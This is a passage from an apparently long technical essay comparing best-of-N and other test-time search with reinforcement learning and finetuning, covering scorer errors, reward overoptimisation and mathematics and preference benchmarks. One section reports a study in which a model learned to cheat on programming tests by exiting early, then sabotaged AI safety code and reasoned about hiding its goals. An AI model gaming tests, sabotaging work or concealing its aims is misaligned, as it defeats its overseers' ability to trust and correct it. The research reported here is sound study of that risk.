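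Schweisthal and colleagues show how to choose N, the number of samples in best-of-N, when only one logged response per problem has a true grade. They weight each logged response by N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the response's rank, estimated using further samples from the policy. From the weighted grades, corrected using a second model that predicts the reward, they estimate the accuracy of best-of-N at each N. Their cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, and uses a single sample if no bound is above zero. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and the OASST scorer, always using N = 256 often gave lower accuracy than not searching. The cautious rule made harmful choices less often than taking the N with the highest estimate.

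Verifiability does help search here, because developers can use an answer key to find out beforehand how many samples are too many. When the task is giving advice, they need new human judgments to check this. But developers can also use an answer key to decide when to stop training, so this is not a reason to prefer search.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

With some inaccurate scorers, quality keeps rising with every extra sample and never peaks. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. On average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean then comes from quality and half from error. With 16 samples, the quality of the best-scoring answer averages 1.25 above the mean, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. If the system scores each answer four times with fresh errors and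 averages the results, the 1.25 rises to 1.58.

Averaging does not remove systematic errors, because the scorer repeats them. Search also returns overrated answers far more often than their overall rate suggests, since an overrated answer is more likely to get the highest score. In the table above, 1% of answers were overrated, but best-of-64 returned one nearly half the time.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of each kind of error remains when a system spends more compute on judging. They took pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. If m is the probability that the wrong solution scores at least as high as the correct one, then

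m = m² + m(1 − m).

If the judge misorders a pair of solutions, one correct and one wrong, with probability m, then m² is called the squared bias and m(1 − m) the variance. A pair that the judge misorders 90% of the time contributes 0.81 to the squared bias and 0.09 to the variance. Averaging more judgments pushes m towards 0 if the correct solution has the higher average score, and towards 1 if the wrong one does. The variance shrinks towards 0 in both cases, but in the second the judge becomes consistently wrong.

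In the main experiments, two open models each wrote 128 solutions per problem in competition mathematics, programming and puzzles, and judged their own solutions. The team's preferred method scored the solutions in random groups of four, regrouping them each round. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By the twentieth round, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and by extrapolation its share would eventually reach 91% to 99%. On average, the accuracy of the selected solutions levelled off 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

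One problem illustrates such a bias. It gives three equations for positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, which is 1/576. Of 128 solutions, 45 were correct and 67 answered 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The error came from assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1, which the problem doesn't state. Repeated judging also fails, because one of the wrong solutions scored 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 separate evaluations. When the judge saw that solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations. The other solutions provided information that repeated separate evaluations would not have added. In one group, the judge started from the disagreement between the final answers and traced it to the unstated assumption.

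A different judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's solutions, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 in programming. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. All these tasks have checkable answers, so systematic error is not limited to subjective rewards.

Pooling several scorers works only as far as their errors differ. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers. Each of k scorers reports log-odds for the correct answer that average 1 and have standard deviation σ, and every pair of scorers has correlation η. The pool is right with probability

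Φ(√(k / (σ²(1 + η(k − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, a single scorer is right 69% of the time and 16 independent ones are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 scorers reach only 80%, and no number of them can exceed 82%. Reward models that learned from the same human ratings, like those for helpfulness and honesty in Shen and colleagues' study, would probably gain little from pooling.

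Wang and colleagues also tested a scorer whose error rate they set themselves, on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. Without the scorer, their model answered 63.4% correctly. Following the scorer alone gave exactly the scorer's accuracy, so a scorer that was right half the time would have made the system worse. They avoided most of this loss by combining the scorer with the model's own probabilities, using weights set on 200 questions with known answers. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its best weight became negative because its choices then helped identify wrong answers.

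### The dispute over best-of-N

If high scores are the least trustworthy, always choosing the highest-scoring answer looks unwise. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) formalized this argument in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assumed that the scorer's squared error is small on average over the reference model's answers, and they judged each method by the average true reward of its output. A small average error still allows a few rare answers to be scored far too high, and best-of-N tends to select those answers. They proved that best-of-N can do worse than necessary even with the best choice of N.

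Their alternative is *pessimistic* selection, which limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chances. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the difference in terms of weights. The softened version of best-of-N uses the same exponential weights as the exact solution for KL-penalised training, exp(r/λ) for a score r, while the pessimistic rule uses weights proportional to r. With λ = 0.1, exponential weighting makes an answer that scores 0.9 about 20 times as likely as one that scores 0.6. Linear weighting makes it 1.5 times as likely.

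Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend the simpler rule, although Block was also an author of the paper that criticised it. They point out that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the size of a score has no clear meaning. They therefore measure a scorer by ε, the rate at which it misorders two random answers from the reference model. They measure a method by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is better than one from the reference model. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of any other policy π* by at most

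N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref), with M = N / log(1/ε).

The first term is the loss from scoring errors. It grows with N because best-of-N can make a misjudged answer up to N times as frequent. The second term is the loss from having too few samples, and it measures how much of π*'s probability lies above M times the reference model's. If π* always gives one of the reference model's best 1% of answers, this term is 0.84 for M = 16, 0.5 for M = 50 and zero from M = 100 onwards. A good N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block also prove that any rule that uses only samples and scores does about as badly as this bound in some case, apart from a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in that sense.

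The guarantee disappears if N is too large, so they propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M. With N = 256 and M = 16, the system picks at random among the 16 highest scorers. Drawing more samples then does no harm, though developers have to tune M instead of N. In the example with 1% overrated answers, picking at random from the top fifth of a large sample would be correct about 95% of the time, because that fifth contains 19 correct answers for every overrated one. Best-of-N was correct at most 83% of the time, so a logarithmic factor can evidently hide a difference that matters in practice.

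The two positions are compatible because they use different measures. A win rate doesn't reflect how much worse a losing answer is. Suppose a system's replies beat the reference model's nine times in ten by 0.1 points and lose the tenth time by 5 points. The win rate is 90%, but the average reward falls by 0.41. For advice that could damage a family relationship, average reward is the more sensible measure, and Huang and colleagues' concern remains. If answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N is optimal when N is chosen well. Under that condition, search has a cleaner theoretical guarantee where the true reward is checkable.

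Hsu and colleagues propose choosing between the rules separately for each prompt. They scale scores to a maximum of 1 and assume that the share of answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, only 1 answer in 10,000 is within 0.01 of the top, so the system needs strong selection to benefit from such answers. With κ = 4, nearly a third of answers are that close, so strong selection adds little and, in their bound, mainly increases exposure to scoring errors. Their method estimates κ from the highest scores and uses it to set the weighting somewhere between exponential and linear.

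The experiments used up to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three policies and four reward models. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N typically improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic one and avoided best-of-N's later decline. But the estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, so the method is of little use to a system that draws five or sixteen. In a separate test on general instructions, κ varied widely between prompts even though the scorer was the same, which counts against any rule that chooses a method by the type of reward.

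### How far an error spreads

When search selects a bad answer, the model doesn't change, so developers can stop the scorer's mistakes at once by replacing it. Until then, systematic mistakes can affect many people. For example, a scorer that overrates flattery will select flattering replies for anyone whose prompt invites them.

In a search with several stages, an error can also spread within a single problem. Buvanesh and colleagues describe this in a method where the model repeatedly reads samples of its earlier solutions and writes new ones. On one programming problem, the share of responses that tried to call tools, which the task didn't allow, rose from 5.8% of the first 128 to 40% after ten rounds. Scoring the responses and dropping the lower half after each round brought that share close to zero and raised accuracy on the problem from 40% to 87%. Even without this filtering, the search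 would have left the model unchanged for the next problem.

Training on a faulty reward changes the model's weights, so the effects can appear on prompts that the reward never graded. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests seem to pass. Then they used reinforcement learning on real training tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks, and the model learned to cheat.

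The model's behaviour also got worse in ways that no reward had encouraged. In a task involving code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned about how to hide them. Ordinary safety training on conversations later improved how it behaved in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted more independently. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The faulty reward alone therefore doesn't explain why the misbehaviour spread beyond cheating.

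The researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating worked, so the study shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not that it is common. The spread is still the most serious harm from an inaccurate reward discussed here. The reward was a set of program tests, which most people would call verifiable.

### Does the theory favour training when rewards are noisy?

None of these theorems compares search with finetuning. The closest link is that KL-penalised training and softened best-of-N both target π*, which suggests that an inaccurate reward affects both equally. If the reward overrates an answer, π* gives that answer too much probability, whether the system approximates π* by sampling or by changing weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, π* can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as frequent as in the reference model, and best-of-N can make it at most N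 times as frequent, but training without a penalty has no such limit.

Random error gives training a modest advantage, because training averages out the error once, while search has to do so for every prompt. Suppose the scorer that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones makes fresh errors each time. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the policy still does best by being correct. The exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), or about 20 for β = 0.2, which would raise accuracy from 20% to 83%. Filtering with the same scorer reached only 43%. Search can average out the errors by returning only answers that pass three independent checks. This multiplies the odds by 27 and gives 87% accuracy, but it requires about six samples per accepted answer.

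Random errors in preference pairs have a similar effect. If annotators or their software reverse 10% of the labels at random, a unanimous preference looks like a 90% preference, and DPO learns a weaker preference in the right direction.

The strongest theoretical argument for training applies when the reward's errors are consistent on each prompt but unrelated across prompts. The judge of the logarithm problem made the same mistake almost every time, so repeated scoring would do little to help a user who asked that question. In training, that problem would be one among thousands. If the judge's mistakes on the others were unrelated to it, their effects on the weights would largely cancel, as random noise does.

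This argument depends on the mistakes having no shared pattern, and a shared pattern seems most likely when the reward is subjective. A preference model that overrates long or confident replies does so whatever the topic. Every such prompt then pushes the weights in the same direction, and the policy learns to be long-winded or overconfident everywhere. This kind of error is a reason against training, especially when the KL penalty is weak.

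Developers can look for such a pattern before choosing a method by collecting the highest-scoring answers to varied prompts, asking people to judge them, and comparing the ones that the scorer overrated. If those answers share a length, a tone or a trick, training on the reward will teach the model to reproduce it. If they have nothing visible in common, training may average out the errors, while search will still select overrated answers on individual prompts.

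## In mathematics, does search beat further training?

A reward that is easy to check is also the best kind to train on. Reinforcement learning can use the answer key directly, while search usually has to rely on a learned scorer, so checkability may help training at least as much as it helps search. The MAHALO result doesn't rule this out, because search there beat only offline DPO, which makes little use of the key.

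In mathematics, search has done well compared with larger pretrained models and with training to imitate worked solutions, but results are mixed when it is compared with reinforcement learning.

### A small model with search or a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared beam search with best-of-N on MATH using PaLM 2. They also tested whether extra test-time compute can replace a larger model, by comparing the same small model, given extra compute for each answer, with a model about 14 times larger that answers once.

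Both systems had the same total budget for pretraining and use. By the usual estimate, pretraining takes 6·N·D_pre operations, where N is the number of parameters and D_pre the number of training tokens. Generating D_inf tokens takes 2·N·D_inf operations, which the team doubled to cover the scorer. Making the model M times larger multiplies both amounts by M. For the same total, the small model can instead multiply the computation it spends on answers by

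M + (3/2)(D_pre/D_inf)(M − 1).

This multiple depends on how much people will use the model. The team tried three cases with M = 14. If the model generates 0.08 tokens for every token of pretraining, it can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. The multiple falls to about 63 at 0.4 tokens and about 16 at 11 tokens.

The small model used this computation either for search with a PRM or for *revision*, in which it writes an answer and then tries to improve it by looking at its earlier attempts. Models generally revise mathematics badly when only prompted to do so, so the team finetuned theirs on sequences of up to four wrong solutions followed by a correct one. The finetuned model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a scorer or a vote had to choose among the versions. Successive revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions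 and independent attempts worked best on harder ones. When the team set the mixture by difficulty, 64 samples gave better results than best-of-N with 256.

The small model generally outperformed the larger one on the three easiest of five difficulty levels, and sometimes on the fourth. It also did better when the expected use was light. The larger model was usually the better choice for the hardest problems or for heavy use. Its advantage on the hardest problems follows from the limit on coverage.

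The comparison somewhat favors the small model. To sort the problems by difficulty, the team drew 2,048 samples for each one and checked them against the answer key, but they didn't count this compute in the budget.

More importantly, Snell and colleagues compared search with pretraining, not with finetuning. They didn't count the compute used for finetuning because it is negligible next to that of pretraining. The obvious missing comparison is therefore with the same small model after reinforcement learning on the 12,000 training problems, which would have taken far less compute than a model 14 times larger. Revision isn't a pure alternative to training either, since it only worked after finetuning.

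Later results of the same kind are more dramatic. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports that, with well-chosen search, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, on both MATH and the 2024 AIME competition. These comparisons are again between different models, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning would have improved the small models.

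### What verification adds to imitation

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) grouped together all methods that use a reward, whether in search or in reinforcement learning, and compared them with supervised finetuning on worked solutions. They call this finetuning *verifier-free* because nothing grades the policy's own attempts.

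Their measure of success counts speed as well as correctness. The policy has a budget of H tokens per problem. It earns nothing until it reaches the right answer, and then 1 for every remaining token. If H is 1,000 in the seating problem, a solution that subtracts 48 from 120 and finishes after 100 tokens earns 900, while one that lists the possible orders one by one and finishes after 800 tokens earns 200.

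The theorem needs two conditions on the model before finetuning:

- *Heterogeneity* means that its solutions to the same problem differ a lot in how much they earn. A model that sometimes subtracts and sometimes lists all the orders is heterogeneous.
- *Anti-concentration* means that it has a reasonable chance of writing a solution that earns clearly more than its own average. The short solution must turn up fairly often, not once in a million attempts.

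Imitation works less well when the example solutions vary, with some short and others long and wandering. The examples aren't marked as better or worse, so the model has to learn to reproduce them all. With n worked solutions, the resulting policy can fall short of the best achievable policy by about H/√n in the worst case. A method that gets n graded samples instead falls short by at most about H/n, provided the model is anti-concentrated, because it can find the better solutions among the model's own attempts and favour them. If n grows in proportion to H, imitation's shortfall grows like √H, while the other method's stays constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are 100 and 1 when H and n are both 10,000, and 200 and 1 when both are 40,000.

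The team tested this on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For imitation, they joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one and finetuned the model on these sequences to teach it to keep trying until it succeeded. They compared this with best-of-N, using an ORM trained on the model's own graded solutions. Best-of-N was about 8 times as efficient with test-time compute and about 6 times as efficient with training data. Both conditions seemed to hold in practice. For the second, about a quarter of the correct solutions had rewards far enough above the average.

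The stitched solutions are artificial training examples, so a further test on s1, which was finetuned on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, is important. With the same test-time compute, using a trained scorer to choose among many short answers did better than letting s1 think for longer.

When the team grouped the MATH problems by heterogeneity, finetuning by imitation beat best-of-N on the most uniform group, though most problems were more varied. In that group, there was little variety to make imitation harder, while the scorer's mistakes still hurt best-of-N.

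The theorem also compares the methods only with teachers fairly close to the original model, so it doesn't cover imitating a much stronger model.

The theorem groups best-of-N with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle the choice between search and training. Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a small artificial task, where it also beat imitation unless the starting model was very uniform. On MATH they tested only best-of-N, because online reinforcement learning with long budgets needed too much compute. Their work is good evidence that verification is worth using, but it doesn't show whether to use it for search or for training, so it doesn't answer the opening objection.

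### Reinforcement learning with the answer key

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first version, R1-Zero, was trained without worked solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, using only rules that rewarded a correct answer and the required format.

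*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of example solutions in a conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It then had the model write many candidate answers, kept the best, and finetuned on about 800,000 samples, made up of these answers and other material. It used learned rewards for human preferences only in the last stage.

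DeepSeek thus gave the most checkable reward to training. It did select among candidates, but it used the winners as training data.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests four reasons why DeepSeek did not need a process reward model (PRM). In mathematics and code, whether the answer is right or wrong gives enough signal, even for long solutions. A policy can learn to write steps that look correct to a PRM but aren't. GRPO already shows which approaches work by comparing several solutions to the same problem. Rewarding every step might also discourage the model from making a mistake and then correcting it. The book concludes that verifiability makes PRMs unnecessary.

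This is almost the opposite of Shen and colleagues' conclusion that PRM-guided search helps most when rewards are verifiable. The two are compatible, since the textbook is about rewards for training and Shen and colleagues are writing about scorers for search. But the textbook's reasoning shows why a team with an answer key might never build a PRM.

### When the untrained model gets many attempts

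If reinforcement learning taught a model new ways to solve problems, search on the original model could never fully replace it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using a measure called *pass@k*. A model passes a problem if at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

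One study compared *base models*, which have had pretraining but no finetuning, with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions were far ahead, in one comparison by nearly 30%. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of harder quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose over time, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

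Lucky guesses could explain this pattern, since a model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, the 25 with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They found that the base model also overtook the trained model in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

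Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Training concentrates probability on the approaches that earned rewards, which can leave too little for a rare approach that another problem needs. Finetuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

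Pass@k results don't show that search on a base model beats reinforcement learning, because pass@k is best-of-k with a perfect scorer, which nobody has when a user asks a mathematics question. An invented example with two problems shows how much the scorer matters. Training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on the other from 2% to 0.1%. In the filtering rows, the system samples until the scorer accepts an answer. Both scorers come from the earlier seating example and accept 90% of correct answers.

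| System | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Base model, 128 attempts, perfect scorer | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 128 attempts, perfect scorer | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| Base model, scorer that accepts 5% of wrong answers | 89% | 27% | 58% |
| Base model, scorer that accepts 30% of wrong answers | 56% | 6% | 31% |

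Searching the base model with the good scorer beats taking one answer from the trained model, but searching with the poor one does much worse. The published pass@k curves show only that the base model's samples include correct solutions.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues. It accepts their result for standard training and traces it to groups without a correct solution, which give no learning signal on exactly the problems that would require something new. The paper argues that training can move the limit if a curriculum orders the problems so that the model builds up to the hard ones. It sensibly proposes to count a model as having gained something new if it solves problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of attempts.

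Developers of large models have also adopted pass@k. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it for hard problems because base models often make formatting errors and their answers vary widely between samples. The report adds that two other recent base models, from Alibaba's Qwen series and from NVIDIA, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt, but only in a small share of samples. NVIDIA has published a pass@32 figure for AIME 2024. Like all pass@k figures, these are upper limits for search. The term "base model" is also becoming looser. The AliceAI developers found pass@k especially informative after a reasoning stage in the base model's training, so a strong base model may already have received some of the training that reinforcement learning used to provide.

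### Better sampling without a reward

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce good solutions more often, a better sampling method might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training and using only the model's own probabilities to score solutions.

They sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes probable answers more probable and the rest less so. Low temperature, a common sampling setting, instead applies the power to one token at a time, so the two methods can favour different beginnings. Suppose a solution to the seating problem can begin by subtracting, which leads to one full answer with probability 0.4, or by listing, which leads to three full answers with probability 0.2 each. Listing is the more probable beginning,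 at 0.6. With α = 4, a solution sampled at low temperature begins by subtracting only 16% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much less than 0.6⁴. One sampled from the power distribution begins by subtracting 84% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much more than 3 × 0.2⁴. The power distribution favours beginnings that lead to one high-probability solution over those that lead to many less probable ones.

Nobody can compute the rescaling exactly, because that would require summing over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions. It always accepts a new version that is probable enough and sometimes accepts a less probable one. After ten attempts,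 the model writes the next block.

For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives accuracy with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
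| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH, GRPO raised the two Qwen models by 29 and 24 percentage points, roughly ten times the gain from offline DPO in the MAHALO study. But base models start with low scores, and simply lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, achieved two thirds of the gain for one model and just over half for the other. Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO. GRPO hardly helped Phi, probably more because the training run was poor than because sampling is strong.

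Power sampling beat GRPO on programming with all three models, but the comparison is unfair to GRPO because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. A team that cared about programming would have trained on programs too. The results do show an advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, since Phi got worse at programming after training on mathematics, and sampling carries no such risk. Power sampling also beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness graded by a language model, but the GRPO models hadn't trained for that either.

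Power sampling also kept the variety that Yue and colleagues found missing after reinforcement learning. Its pass@k on MATH was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

Karan and Du's method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. They calculate that using it on a set of problems takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight solutions per problem. But once trained, the GRPO model can answer later users with the ordinary number of tokens. The comparison also gives the GRPO model only one attempt, though with the same number of tokens it could have written eight or nine solutions and taken a vote. Later work tries to reduce the computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

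A model's own probabilities aren't always a good guide for search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* used them to score beam search on three models. Keeping four paths instead of one didn't change Qwen's accuracy and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With a PRM as the scorer and nothing else changed, keeping four paths raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. Power sampling may avoid this problem because it evaluates longer stretches of text and keeps some randomness, whereas beam search discards every path that looks less probable early on. Karan and Du also found a moderate α best and warn that the most probable answer isn't necessarily the best one.

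### Search on models that reason at length

Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's has changed the models that search works with. They now write out long reasoning before they answer, and often correct themselves along the way. In the seating problem, such a model might first count 24 ways for Ann and Ben to sit together and get an answer of 96, then account for the two swapping places and correct the answer to 72.

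Solutions like this are difficult for PRMs. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that PRMs typically treat everything after a wrong step as wrong too. It found that they did particularly badly on solutions that recover from a mistake, and argues that their errors grow with the length of the reasoning. The second point is plausible because a PRM that misjudges 1% of steps independently makes at least one mistake in about 10% of ten-step solutions but in 87% of 200-step solutions. When a solution's score is the lowest or the product of its step scores, one mistake can be enough to reject a good solution.

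Training process reward models (PRMs) differently could reduce the problem. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) found that existing PRMs were better suited to finished answers than to the reasoning before them, and trained a new one on both. A PRM that estimates value, meaning the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, instead of the correctness of each step should also give smaller penalties for mistakes from which the model usually recovers.

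The direct evidence on these models is discouraging for beam search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam held more than two paths. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, the extra computation left accuracy level or lowered it. The contrast between probabilities and PRM scores suggests that the scorer may be part of the problem, so these results don't rule out a gain from a PRM that can accurately score long reasoning.

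Even on ordinary models, it has been hard to justify the extra computation that step-by-step search requires. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that no form of tree search beat best-of-N, although all used more computation. The PRM became less reliable deeper into a solution and on problems unlike its training data. The tree search with the best average rank was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used the PRM's score only at the end of a solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) reported more encouraging results. With 64 candidates and the small Phi-3.5-mini model, beam search without a reward model solved 53.0% of 500 MATH problems, best-of-N 65.8% and step-level search with a PRM 66.4%. Adding a penalty to limit over-optimisation of the PRM's scores raised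 step-level search's score to 70.2%, and the penalised version was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. PRMs evidently contain useful information about steps, much of which ordinary step-level search fails to use.

Sampling several complete answers has worked better. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested models with and without long reasoning on MATH, AIME and graduate-level science questions. A plain majority vote beat best-of-N and revision for both kinds of model. This supports using extra test-time compute in mathematics, but not search with a reward, because a plain majority vote uses no reward.

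### Which training does search beat?

Search clearly beat offline preference tuning in the MAHALO study, but that is one study, and its process reward model (PRM) was unusually strong. The argument against imitation is broader because a theorem supports it as well as experiments, but it applies when solutions vary a good deal and the teacher is not far ahead of the student.

Search has no clear lead over reinforcement learning with an answer key. Karan and Du's study comes closest to a direct comparison. GRPO scored higher than their method on MATH in both successful training runs and used a ninth of the tokens per answer. However, their method isn't PRM-guided search, and a good PRM might have closed the gap. In separate studies, Shen and colleagues' search took a general 7-billion-parameter model to 79.9% on MATH, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the same specialised family as the PRM that guided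 that search, reached 78.5% after GRPO with one attempt per problem. The starting models and test conditions differ too much for the 1.4-point gap to be meaningful, but a team with access to the specialised model could have trained it and not needed search.

A decisive experiment would compare reinforcement learning with search guided by a PRM, using the same answer key to train the policy in one case and the PRM in the other. Both methods would start from the same model and use the same number of tokens on new problems. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Shen and colleagues make: in mathematics, methods that make good use of the answer key beat methods that don't, and both search and reinforcement learning can make good use of it.

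## For human values and preferences, does training do more than search?

When the reward is a human judgment, training has no answer key to give it an advantage over search. Both methods usually rely on a preference model trained on people's comparisons, so the comparison between them is more even than in mathematics. Shen and colleagues expect training to matter more here, although in their results search produced larger gains in helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The reward models that guided their search probably also graded its outputs, so studies with human raters or another separate grader are the most useful.

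### What human raters preferred

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They first finetuned it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser. Then they trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They used it both for reinforcement learning with PPO and for best-of-64 sampling, which required no further training.

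With the largest model (175 billion parameters), human raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the finetuned model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred the answers from reinforcement learning to those same ordinary answers only 58% of the time. The raters were separate from the reward model, so the search results were not judged by the same model that selected them.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Search had 64 attempts per question. It could also visit many more websites and evaluate the results with hindsight, which matters when a page's contents are unpredictable. Reinforcement learning needed careful tuning. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the finetuned model and best-of-N, so it may have scored those more reliably than answers from the reinforcement learning model. Including more of the reinforcement learning model's answers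 in its training data might have narrowed the gap.

Two years later, another comparison had the opposite result. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model finetuned on 10,000 example answers. They collected human preferences between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on those preferences, and used it for both PPO and best-of-N. Crowdworkers then compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

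| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Best-of-N | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (finetuning on the answers best-of-N selects) | 45.7% |
| Starting model | 44.3% |
| Further finetuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9% |

PPO's lead over best-of-N is 4.4 percentage points, less than twice its standard error if the two sets of ratings are independent. The training methods differ from one another by much more. Only PPO did better than search. Expert iteration kept little of search's gain, and simple finetuning on preferred answers made the model worse.

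Some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. Answers averaged 278 characters before either method, 570 with best-of-16, and even more with PPO. The crowdworkers liked long answers. They even ranked the small PPO model above ChatGPT, which Dubois and colleagues had prompted to stay under 1,000 characters.

The value of N is also unclear. The paper labels the 50.7% result as best-of-1,024 but elsewhere gives 51% for best-of-16. Either one label is wrong or the extra 1,008 samples made almost no difference.

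### The same task with a steadier judge

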